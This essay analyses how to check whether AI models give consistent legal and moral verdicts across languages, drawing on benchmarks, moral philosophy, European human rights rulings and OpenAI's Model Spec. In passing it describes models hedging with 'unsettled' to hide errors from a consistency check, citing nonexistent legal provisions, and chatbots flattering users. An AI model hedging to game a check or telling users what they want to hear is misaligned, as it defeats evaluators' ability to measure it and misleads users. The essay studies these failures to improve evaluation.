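A prompt can specify the place, date, court and body of law and still have more than one defensible answer. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that AI systems are harder to evaluate on legal tasks with no clear correct answer. Researchers often leave such questions out of their tests. Chen and colleagues dropped exam questions with several accepted answers, and Yang and colleagues kept only questions with exactly one legally defensible answer, so high scores on these tests don't show how models handle contested law.

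Some disagreements disappear once the prompt is more precise. If two appeals courts have read a statute differently, the checker can name one of them in the prompt so that the question has a single answer. If no court has decided the point, the right verdict is "unsettled", and a model should reach it in every language.

Allowing "unsettled" as a verdict comes at a price, because a model can hide mistakes behind it. Let $D$ be the share of answer pairs in which one answer is "yes" and the other "no". Suppose that a share $h$ of all answers now switch to "unsettled", regardless of what they would otherwise have been. The share of pairs that still contradict each other is

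$$D' = (1-h)^2 D.$$

Suppose a model answers a settled yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently in each language. Without "unsettled" as a possible verdict, 32% of answer pairs contradict each other. If half of the answers switch to "unsettled", only 8% do. The checker could also count "unsettled" against "yes" or "no" as a disagreement, but then 58% of pairs would differ, most of them without a direct contradiction.

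To limit this evasion, the checker can accept "unsettled" only if the answer names authorities on both sides or explains which point the courts have left open. The test should also include some settled questions. For example, England has no general duty to rescue, so a model that calls this question "unsettled" is hedging.

The checker could instead ask for the probability that a court would find a duty. Answers of 45% and 55% then count as close, although they would be "no" and "yes" if the model had to choose. But the checker has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, and any error smaller than that goes unnoticed. To find out whether the model's probabilities are accurate, someone would have to compare them with real decisions in many cases.

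Discretion is a different case because the law deliberately leaves the judge a choice. When someone is convicted of failing to help, German judges can choose between a fine and prison, so two judges may lawfully impose different sentences for similar conduct. Chen and colleagues therefore allowed some leeway when they had models predict the outcomes of Taiwanese criminal cases. One measure counted a predicted prison term as correct if it was within three months of the real sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met this standard in about half of the cases.

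The law may leave the choice to the judge, but it doesn't let that choice depend on the language in which someone later asks about the case. If a model suggests fines that average 2,500 euros in German and 6,000 euros in Turkish for the same facts, it is inconsistent even if both amounts are lawful. It is also inconsistent if most of its French answers to an unsettled question favour the tenant and most of its Spanish answers favour the landlord.

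Checking for this requires comparing how often each verdict occurs in each language. One answer per language isn't enough, since a model that says "yes" half the time in both languages will give conflicting answers in half of all pairs without favouring either language. Comparing rates requires a much larger test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% "yes" answers at the usual 5% significance level, a checker needs about 93 answers in each language.

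### SafeWorld: rules from fifty countries

An early attempt to test whether models respect local rules came from Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEWORLD*. They had GPT-4-turbo list 100 norms and laws for each of the 50 most populous countries, then add rules for regions and ethnic groups within them. Other AI systems and people from the places concerned checked the results. This produced 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 public policies, from which the researchers built 2,342 test queries of four types:

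| Query | Expected response | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario breaks a rule of the place in question | Point out the rule | 641 |
| No place named, but the scenario breaks rules in some places | Cover representative places | 577 |
| Compares two groups' rules or imposes one group's rules on another | Decline to answer directly | 408 |
| The scenario breaks no rule | Answer without a warning | 724 |

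(The four counts add up to 2,350, slightly more than the stated total.) About half of the queries concern laws and the rest concern norms.

The scoring had several parts. First, GPT-4-turbo judged whether the response was of the expected type. For the first two types of query, it also extracted the rules that the response mentioned. If $K$ is the set of rules that the response should mention and $\hat{K}$ the set that it does mention, then

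$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\hat{K} \cap K|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \frac{|\hat{K} \cap K|}{|\hat{K}|}.$$

A response that lists as many rules as possible may have high coverage but will have low faithfulness. A further measure, factuality, is the share of the mentioned rules that another model could confirm online.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Expected type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
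| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 0.141 | 0.560 | 26.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 28.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo, given the correct rules | 0.507 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 33.2% |
| SafeWorldLM | 0.521 | 0.149 | 0.628 | 47.3% |

None of the eleven existing models gave the expected type of response more than 30% of the time, while answering every query without a warning would have scored about 31%. GPT-4-turbo did poorly even though it had generated the rules. It mentioned only half of them even when the prompt supplied them, so being able to generate a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it.

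SafeWorldLM is a small model that Yin and colleagues trained on 45,746 pairs of good and bad responses. Some bad responses were of the wrong type, and others cited a wrong rule. The training helped most with choosing the type of response. Yin and colleagues report that it beat GPT-4-turbo on every measure, but its faithfulness was slightly lower.

These results are better evidence about the models of 2024 than about current ones, and the test also has weaknesses. GPT-4-turbo proposed the rules, wrote the queries and graded most of the responses, so its mistakes could affect all three. According to one example in the paper, India's national law prohibits cow slaughter but some states allow it. India actually has no nationwide ban, and states make their own laws on it. A checker who relied on that example would mark a correct answer about India as wrong.

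The third type of query is also debatable. A lawyer may have good reason to compare two legal systems, and a model that declines isn't much help. Locale-conditioned aggregation avoids this problem by asking about each system separately. SafeWorld's main results don't compare prompt languages, so they are evidence about whether models follow a stated place, but not about whether their answers agree across languages.

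### Newer tests of legal answers

In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of two Gemini Flash models and two small Llama models across languages, using five legal datasets and two general ones. English answers varied less between repeated runs but weren't always the most accurate. A checker who gives more weight to languages with stable answers would therefore favour English even when another language's answers were more accurate.

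The models also tended to choose neutral or positive answers when judging whether something was fair, which can raise agreement without improving the verdicts.

Four models, all now old, often scored below 50% accuracy on *LEXam* (2025), a collection of 7,537 questions in English and German from law exams at the University of Zurich. They scored above 70% on a general test of whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison mainly shows that legal questions were much harder for these models.

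Chen and colleagues come closer to testing within-frame agreement, because they kept the law the same and changed the language. They translated the 2024 Taiwanese exam questions into English and Simplified Chinese and gave them to GPT-4o. Average accuracy was similar in all versions, but results differed between areas of law.

In English, GPT-4o did better on the rules requiring officials to declare their property, which draw heavily on American law. It did worse on taxes, labour disputes and other areas with numerical thresholds specific to Taiwan. The Simplified Chinese version helped with some statutes and hurt with others, apparently because the translation replaced formal legal terms with everyday ones.

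Since similar accuracy doesn't guarantee matching answers, a checker should compare the answers question by question and report the results for each area of law.

One inheritance question shows how voting can select a plausible wrong answer. A father gave each of his two sons 1.5 million Taiwan dollars, one to study abroad and the other to open a shop, and later died leaving 3 million. Taiwanese law treats the money for the shop as an advance on the inheritance but not the money for studying, so the son who studied receives 2.25 million. Eleven of the thirteen models split the 3 million equally, and the other two gave that son even less. Equal shares seem fair in any language, so the models might well have agreed on the same wrong answer if the question had been translated.

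A model's knowledge of the law also varies by jurisdiction. In Yang and colleagues' test, the open model Qwen3-14B correctly answered 95% of questions on Chinese law, 91% on Californian law and 61% on German law. Agreement across languages on one jurisdiction's law is therefore no reason to trust the same model's answers on another's.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

Counting verdicts ignores how a model reached them. Kuzma argues in *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* that a legal conclusion depends on its sources and their rank, exceptions, the burden of proof, procedure, date and language. Very different arguments can therefore end in the same conclusion. For instance, a model might write in German that a tenant can't claim compensation because the landlord did nothing wrong, and in French that the tenant can't because the deadline has passed. Both verdicts are "no", but a tenant who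 still has time to sue needs to know which answer is right.

The conclusion alone also doesn't show whether a later law has superseded the argument, whether another rule defeats it, or whether the question remains unresolved. Kuzma proposes evaluating a structured record of the whole argument against fourteen criteria. A system should build a new record for each jurisdiction, or report that no valid argument exists there. Kuzma applies the proposal only qualitatively, to documented failures of legal AI, so it is unclear how many additional errors it would catch.

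Tests of citations suggest that there is something to catch. Yang and colleagues scored the sources that models cited as well as their conclusions. Their citation score is 100% if a model cites exactly the listed sources, and it falls with every missing or superfluous one. On questions about one named jurisdiction, where these four models nearly always reached the right conclusion, their citation scores were much lower:

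| Model | Citation score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% |

Part of this gap may come from strict scoring, since a lawyer can sometimes support the same conclusion with a different provision. In the Taiwanese criminal cases, only 5.7% of the provisions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited were correct, and 24.1% didn't exist. Some of the other errors may be small, because the scoring distinguished paragraphs and items within an article. The nonexistent provisions are a more serious problem because they can't support any verdict.

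A checker can use Kuzma's argument without applying all fourteen criteria. Each answer could state its verdict, the main provision and its date, and any exception that would change the result. A lawyer would then review contradictory verdicts and matching verdicts that rely on different provisions. This takes more work because the same statute may have a different title or abbreviation in each language, and software has to recognise these as one source before comparing the provisions.

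## Moral questions: which verdicts may differ between cultures

A checker can look up whether French law requires a bystander to help a drowning stranger, but no statute says whether ignoring the stranger is morally wrong. Naming a country also does less for a moral question than for a legal one, because the same sentence can ask different things. "Is it wrong in Turkey to put an elderly father in a care home?" could mean any of these:

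- Do people in Turkey believe that it is wrong?
- Does custom in Turkey expect children to look after a father at home?
- Is it wrong?

Beliefs and customs are facts about a place, so the frame specifies which ones a model should report, but whether an act is wrong may not depend on the place at all.

People's private beliefs can also differ from the customs of their culture. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. A correct description of these men's own beliefs would have been wrong as a description of what they thought their neighbours expected.

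How much a frame settles depends on the case:

| | What people believe | What custom expects | What is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a drowning stranger | A survey can tell, and most people may condemn it even where the law imposes no duty | Usually at least a call for help | Hard to see why the country would matter if helping is safe and easy |
| Putting a parent in a care home | Opinions differ even within families | Varies a good deal between places | May depend partly on custom, because custom affects what the parent was counting on |
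| Punishing same-sex relationships by law | A survey can tell, if people dare to answer honestly | Neighbours may tolerate couples whom the law threatens | A majority in favour doesn't settle it |

Two replies can give opposite verdicts without contradicting each other. Suppose a model writes in German that it is "wrong" in Turkey for a son to move a parent into a care home, meaning that most people there disapprove, and in French that it is "not wrong", meaning that the son did nothing he should regret. A checker who compares only the verdicts will record a contradiction, so each prompt should ask about only one of these meanings, for example "Do most adults in Turkey disapprove of this?"

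Research prompts don't always distinguish what people believe is right from what is right. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared opinion surveys with models' scores for two sentence patterns, "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}" and "In {country}, {topic} is {judgment}". The first pattern describes what such surveys measure, but the second could equally be about custom or about what is right.

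### An argument for following local norms

When a prompt asks what is right, is a verdict ever correct because it follows the norms of the named culture? An argument that it is goes like this:

1. Some norms bind people only where others share them.
2. The stated frame identifies the norm that people there share.
3. So a verdict that follows the frame is correct.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If only some norms bind locally, a verdict that follows the frame is correct only when the question falls under one of those norms. Someone has to decide whether each question does, and philosophers disagree about how many do.

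Moral universalists hold that at least some moral principles apply to everyone, but they can accept that duties vary. Scanlon (1998), in *What We Owe to Each Other*, calls one such position parametric universalism, in which the principle stays fixed and local conditions determine what it requires. Suppose the principle is that nobody may abandon people who have reasonably relied on them. If parents saved little because children in their culture customarily support their parents, a son who refuses to help violates the principle. If parents paid into a pension and expect to use professional care, a son who finds them a good care home might not violate it. A checker can therefore accept different verdicts about the two sons without assuming moral relativism.

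Relativists such as Harman (1975) go further, arguing in *Moral Relativism Defended* that an act is wrong of someone only in relation to an implicit agreement among people, just as an animal is large only in comparison with some group. This would explain why many people think it worse to harm a stranger than to withhold help. Rich and poor both gain from a rule against harming each other, but the rich gain less from a rule that everyone must help, so the two groups agree to only a weak duty to help. On this view, where people have settled on a stronger duty, bystanders really do owe strangers more. Harman applies this only to judgments about what a person ought to have done, so an outsider can still call someone evil even if that person shares none of the outsider's norms.

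Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, uses the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to save the child, even if it means getting muddy, because people should prevent something very bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. This argument doesn't rely on custom or agreement. The child is in the same danger in England as in Germany, and it would be odd to tell the parents that the duty to help was weaker because their neighbours had agreed it was. Harman can reply that most people who find the example compelling already share a norm of helping, but that explains why they agree with Singer without showing that they are mistaken.

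Disagreement between cultures doesn't settle whether moral verdicts may differ between them. Rachels (1986), in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, points out that societies have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth. A better argument starts from what best explains the disagreement. Mackie (1977), in *Ethics*, suggests that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. If ways of life produce moral views like this, the views are poor evidence that any moral view is correct, whether everywhere or only locally. Mackie concluded that no moral judgment is objectively true.

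The case for letting the verdict vary is strongest for caring for parents, because both universalists and relativists can explain why custom matters there. It is weaker for the drowning stranger and weakest for a law that punishes same-sex relationships. Such a law doesn't protect anything that a couple's neighbours have reasonably relied on, and the couple may never have accepted the norm behind it. Even a relativist can reject it, since relativists can hold, as Wong does in *Natural Moralities* (2006), that there is more than one true morality but that human nature and the need for cooperation rule out many moralities.

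### Repeating a repressive norm

More than sixty countries have laws against same-sex relationships. If a model replies "Yes, it is wrong here" to someone in one of them, it presents the view of a government or a majority as its own verdict. The person asking may be a frightened teenager. A checker who rewards the model for fitting its answers to the user's jurisdiction or culture would reward this reply.

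The objection is a decisive reason not to treat a local norm as the answer to what is right. It is a weaker reason not to describe the norm, since the teenager may need to know that the law is dangerous and that many neighbours disapprove. The AI can explain both without calling the relationship wrong.

Descriptions of public opinion can also change what people do, though. When Bursztyn and colleagues told some of the Saudi men how many others supported women working, those men became more willing to help their wives look for jobs. A model that overstates how many people hold a repressive view could have the opposite effect. Where a survey exists, the model should therefore give the percentage who hold the view and the survey's date, instead of writing that "people in this country believe" something. If the law makes honest answers risky, the model should add that the survey probably understates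 dissent.

### Disagreement within a country

Even where norms bind only those who share them, the name of a country may not identify a shared norm. Psychologists measure this by splitting the variation in people's answers into a part between countries and a part within them:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

$\rho$ would be 1 if everyone within each country agreed but countries differed, and 0 if all countries had the same average.

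Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, analysed three large international surveys of what people consider important in life. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and most of the variation was between people in the same country. Only conformity seemed likely to be a value that people within a culture share and that distinguishes their culture from others.

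Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and two countries have averages one standard deviation above and below that of a typical country. If scores in each country follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring country will score above a random person from the lower-scoring one only 68% of the time. A model that uses country to guess which person holds a value more strongly will therefore be wrong about nearly one pair in three.

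Broad values such as kindness probably vary less between countries than views on particular acts. The survey comparison of eleven countries found that they differ sharply on whether homosexuality is justifiable. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the guess would be right 82% of the time. The frame is then much more informative, but it still misdescribes a large minority, which on this question includes most of the people whom the norm harms.

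Averages hide such minorities. Mohammadi and colleagues scored answers to a 2013 Pew Research Center survey as 1 for "morally acceptable", −1 for "morally unacceptable" and 0 for "not a moral issue", then averaged them for each country. A country split evenly between acceptance and condemnation therefore gets the same score as one where nobody considers the matter a moral issue. A model should describe the first country as bitterly divided and the second as largely indifferent.

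Mohammadi and colleagues' treatment of missing answers in the World Values Survey may also distort the averages. The survey covers 19 moral issues in 55 countries on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers set missing answers to 0 before averaging. If the zeros were included in the averages, a country where a fifth of people don't answer and the rest average 5 would score 4, and would look less tolerant only because more people didn't answer. The researchers treat these averages as the ground truth for judging models, so a model could be marked wrong for describing a country correctly.

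A relativist can answer that a norm is a practice, not an average of opinions. English has a grammar even though some speakers break its rules, and a village can have a custom of caring for parents even though some sons resent it. That is a fair point about custom, but *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (Moody-Adams, 1997) argues that cultures aren't sealed units with a single moral outlook, and that their members criticise their own practices. A daughter can know the custom and still say that it unfairly leaves all the care to women. If "right" meant "in line with local custom", she would be wrong by definition, and so would every reformer until the reform succeeded.

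Narrower frames help only up to a point. "Among observant families in this town" describes a more uniform group than "in Turkey", but the model has less information about it, and every narrower group still has dissenters. For beliefs and customs, the checker can avoid the problem by accepting "people are divided" as a verdict if surveys show that they are.

### Whose norms apply

Moral questions often involve people from several cultures. Suppose a man who grew up in Turkey and lives in Germany moves his father into a care home there. An aunt in Turkey condemns him. His daughter, who lives in Canada, asks a chatbot in English whether he did wrong. The chatbot could apply the norms of the man who acted, the aunt who judges him or the daughter who asks.

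Philosophers distinguish relativism that judges an act by the norms of the agent's group from relativism that uses the norms of the judge's group. If the agent's norms count, the man's act has one verdict, and the aunt and the daughter should both accept it. If the judge's norms count, the aunt may correctly call the act wrong while a neighbour in Cologne correctly calls it right. A checker could then no longer treat opposite verdicts on one act as a contradiction, because the correct verdict would depend on the speaker.

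The agent's norms don't always give one answer either, because the man belongs to more than one group. His father's circumstances also matter. If his father gave up his flat in Izmir because the son had promised to look after him, that promise matters more than any national average.

The purpose of the question usually shows which norms are relevant. The model needs the aunt's norms to predict whether she will come to the next wedding, and the norms the man and his father lived by to advise the man on what his father was entitled to expect. The daughter may want to know whether to defend her father, which is a question about what is right. "By Turkish norms" doesn't specify which of these questions to answer. A prompt such as "Would most of the father's relatives in Izmir see this as neglect?" is specific enough that a checker can expect the same answer in every language.

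### Judgments that people share across countries

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people in ten languages whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In "Switch", someone diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In "Loop", that track leads back to the five, and only the one person's body stops the trolley from reaching them. In "Footbridge", someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop the trolley.

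On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the rates varied considerably. People accepted the sacrifices less often in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. The researchers suggest that people there have more reason to avoid seeming untrustworthy, since a lost friend or partner is harder to replace.

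The participants were website visitors who chose to take part, so they were probably younger and better educated than the average person in their countries. This makes the exact rates uncertain. Such a sample is very unlikely to produce the same order in 42 countries by chance, though internet users around the world may be more alike than the general populations of their countries are.

These results suggest that a model is probably wrong about a country if it predicts that people there find pushing someone off a bridge more acceptable than diverting a trolley. But a single verdict on Footbridge discards most of the information, because average approval is close to half. A percentage is a better answer, and it should change with the country.

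In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping family, returning favours and respecting property. The judgment was favourable in 961 of 962 cases. The exception was a society in which people admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

Nearly all cultures approve of helping one's family, but that doesn't settle what a son with young children and a job abroad owes his father. Cultures can share all of these values and still rank them differently. The records also describe whole societies, usually in the words of one visiting researcher, so they are likely to miss dissent.

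Agreement between cultures does not prove that a moral verdict is right, just as a model can give the same answer in every language and still be wrong. People everywhere may share a bias. Most past societies accepted slavery in some form, and a survey of their free members might have found little disagreement about it.

### How a European court limits local variation

A common floor, the set of verdicts that must be the same under every frame, needs a basis other than a count of opinions. The European Court of Human Rights has worked on a similar problem for decades. It applies one convention to 46 countries but lets them differ on some moral matters, a latitude lawyers call the margin of appreciation. Bakircioglu, in *Application of the margin of appreciation doctrine in freedom of expression*, traces it to the idea that societies may decide for themselves how to balance individual rights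 against national interests and how to settle conflicts between moral convictions.

The leading case, from 1976, concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which gave schoolchildren advice on subjects including sex. A British court had convicted its publisher, Richard Handyside, for possessing copies he meant to sell. He argued that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, and he lost. According to *Freedom of Expression is Fundamental to Society*, a summary of the judgment, the Court could not find "a uniform European conception of morals" in the member states' laws. The Court therefore thought British courts were better placed to judge whether the book would harm British children, according to EachOther's piece *The Little Red Schoolbook*.

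The Court deferred less to local morals when a state punished people for their private lives. Sex between men was still a crime in Northern Ireland when Jeffrey Dudgeon challenged the law. The Court accepted that many people there sincerely opposed reform, but it ruled in 1981 that the law violated his right to respect for private life.

In 2023 the Court went further, in a case that three same-sex couples brought against Russia for refusing them any legal recognition. GCN's *European Court of Human Rights delivers landmark ruling on same-sex unions* reports that the Russian government called the traditional family "a fundamental value of Russian society". The Court ruled that none of the public interests Russia named outweighed the couples' interest in recognition and protection.

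According to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2023), Russia's margin was narrower because the case touched on the couples' identity and because there was a "clear ongoing trend" among the member states towards recognising same-sex couples. States keep more freedom over the form of recognition. Law & Religion UK's *Is there a right to same-sex marriage under the ECHR?* notes that the Court had not interpreted the right to private life as requiring states to offer marriage.

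Together, these judgments draw a line through a single subject:

| What a state does | May states differ? |
|---|---|
| Punish adults for consensual same-sex relationships in private | no |
| Refuse same-sex couples any legal recognition | no |
| Offer them a registered partnership but not marriage | yes |

A checker could build a common floor in the same way, by splitting a subject into separate questions. For same-sex relationships, it would require the same verdict on punishment everywhere and let the answer on the form of recognition vary. The floor also needs a date, because the Court's position has changed. In 2010 it still gave states considerable freedom over when to introduce legal recognition.

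By referring to a trend, the Court brings back a kind of pooled vote among states, though the vote only helps decide how far they may differ. A state can still lose its freedom to differ because others have changed their laws, and a right that few states recognise gains little from this test. If the Court didn't count identity and other important interests separately, it would protect minorities only after most governments had already decided to.

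### OpenAI's rules on localization

OpenAI faces the same problem because people use its chatbot in most countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes how OpenAI wants to adapt its models for governments, for example in a pilot for students in Estonia. It says that governments want AI that respects local laws and reflects local norms and values. But in ChatGPT, OpenAI allows localization to change only the language or tone of an answer, not the substance or balance of the facts.

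This rule works well for beliefs, customs and laws because they are facts about a place. ChatGPT may describe Turkish attitudes to care homes more gently in Turkish than in English, but it should report the same majority view in both. How it should answer a question about what is right depends on how OpenAI wants moral questions answered in general.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should usually give the relevant context, including laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. The model should clearly say that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide or slavery, are wrong, so these few verdicts should be the same across cultures.

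The document's examples don't show whether a law against same-sex relationships belongs with slavery or with euthanasia. The European Court's judgments, and a 1994 decision by the UN Human Rights Committee on a similar law in Tasmania, support treating it as a human rights violation, but many governments reject that view. A model that calls the law wrong in English but describes "differing perspectives" in Arabic classifies it inconsistently, whichever classification is correct.

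Another example is the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to OpenAI, a good answer explains why many communities trust these councils and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. An answer that says modern courts should replace them counts as a violation. This standard fits a question about what a jirga is, but a balanced description would be a poor answer to a woman who asks whether she must accept a jirga's ruling that gives her in marriage to settle a feud.

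When a model takes no stance in any language, a checker can learn more from the context in its answers than from the matching verdicts. If the Hindi answer on euthanasia lists only religious objections and the English answer lists only arguments from autonomy, the balance has changed with the language, which OpenAI's rule forbids.

#### The exception for legal compliance

The 2025 Model Spec says that localization must never override any principle above a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule in the document, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government that bans favourable statements about same-sex relationships might therefore be able to have them removed from ChatGPT's answers. The exception matters most where norms are most repressive, because governments there are most likely to turn those norms into restrictions on speech.

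OpenAI promises to make such omissions visible. Each affected answer should state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information, so the user knows to look elsewhere. Legal omissions would probably depend on the user's location, not the prompt language. A checker that sends prompts in thirty languages from an office in London may therefore never see an omission that users in another country see every day.

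These limits apply to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the limits but doesn't require them to, so those companies' chatbots may localize moral verdicts more freely.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026, organising it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. The limit on localization and its legal exception were among those principles in 2025, so both evidently still stand.

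The new version also tells the model to follow relevant social norms by default. This is sensible for manners, since a polite way to address a grandmother in Seoul may sound stiff in Sydney. If the rule also covered moral verdicts, it would conflict with another default that OpenAI kept, which is to approach questions objectively.

### Choosing a convenient frame

A user can name whichever culture gives the answer they want. Suppose custom accepts hitting a child in a fifth of the places that a parent might name. If the parent tries ten of them at random, the chance that at least one accepts it is

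$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

The parent can then truthfully say that an AI called it acceptable.

OpenAI's rules allow part of this. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects this policy with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. OpenAI had argued in March that an explicit instruction keeps the change of perspective visible.

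The person who gave the instruction knows which perspective the answer takes, but the other parent, who sees only a screenshot of the reply, can't tell that the question named a distant country. Developers can also set a perspective, and the 2025 Model Spec acknowledges that users may not know about it. The model should therefore state the perspective in its verdict. For example, "By custom in that region, many parents would accept this" is harder to misuse than "This is acceptable."

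A question about a culture also differs from a request for advice. Anyone may ask how people in another country regard hitting children. But if a parent in Berlin asks how to discipline a child, mentioning another country in the prompt doesn't change the child's interests or Germany's ban on hitting children.

A checker can test for this by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing only the culture the user names. The description of local attitudes should change, but the advice to the parent in Berlin should stay the same. If the advice changes too, users can get a different verdict by naming a different culture.

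### Who sets the floor

The European Court's authority comes from a treaty that the member states ratified, and their parliamentarians elect its judges. OpenAI's users have not ratified its Model Spec. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the document, that dozens of people have written parts of it and that public feedback has led to many revisions, but final approval is internal. The company also says it doesn't want to judge morality "at a very broad level", which would happen if its models decided for themselves which instructions are good for society. With a short list of fixed verdicts, OpenAI would still judge morality, but on fewer questions.

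In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association raised the worry about imposing one culture's morals on others. It asked how the declaration could avoid stating only the values of Western Europe and America. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, but most colonised peoples had no vote.

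Requiring unanimity is too strict, although it would answer the worry. If each of fifty cultures independently accepts a possible item for the floor with a probability of 98%, all fifty accept it only 36% of the time. Under this rule, the one society that admired open theft would have been enough to remove respect for property from the floor.

A floor can also overrule a culture without imposing another culture's customs. The ban on slavery overruled many societies that practised it, including those in Europe and America that later claimed credit for ending it. Enslaved people had objected all along, for reasons that didn't depend on belonging to a particular culture. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the people a norm burdens have reason to reject it than where the objection was first written down. By that standard, there is a good case for including a verdict against punishing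 same-sex couples in the floor, but not a verdict on care homes.

People will still disagree about which items belong in the floor, and whoever writes the list will tend to find their own norms obvious. A checker can make this bias easier to detect by publishing a reason for each item and having people from the cultures the list overrules review it. It can also score the models again with each disputed item removed. If one item determines which of two models ranks higher, readers who reject that item should be able to see the ranking without it.
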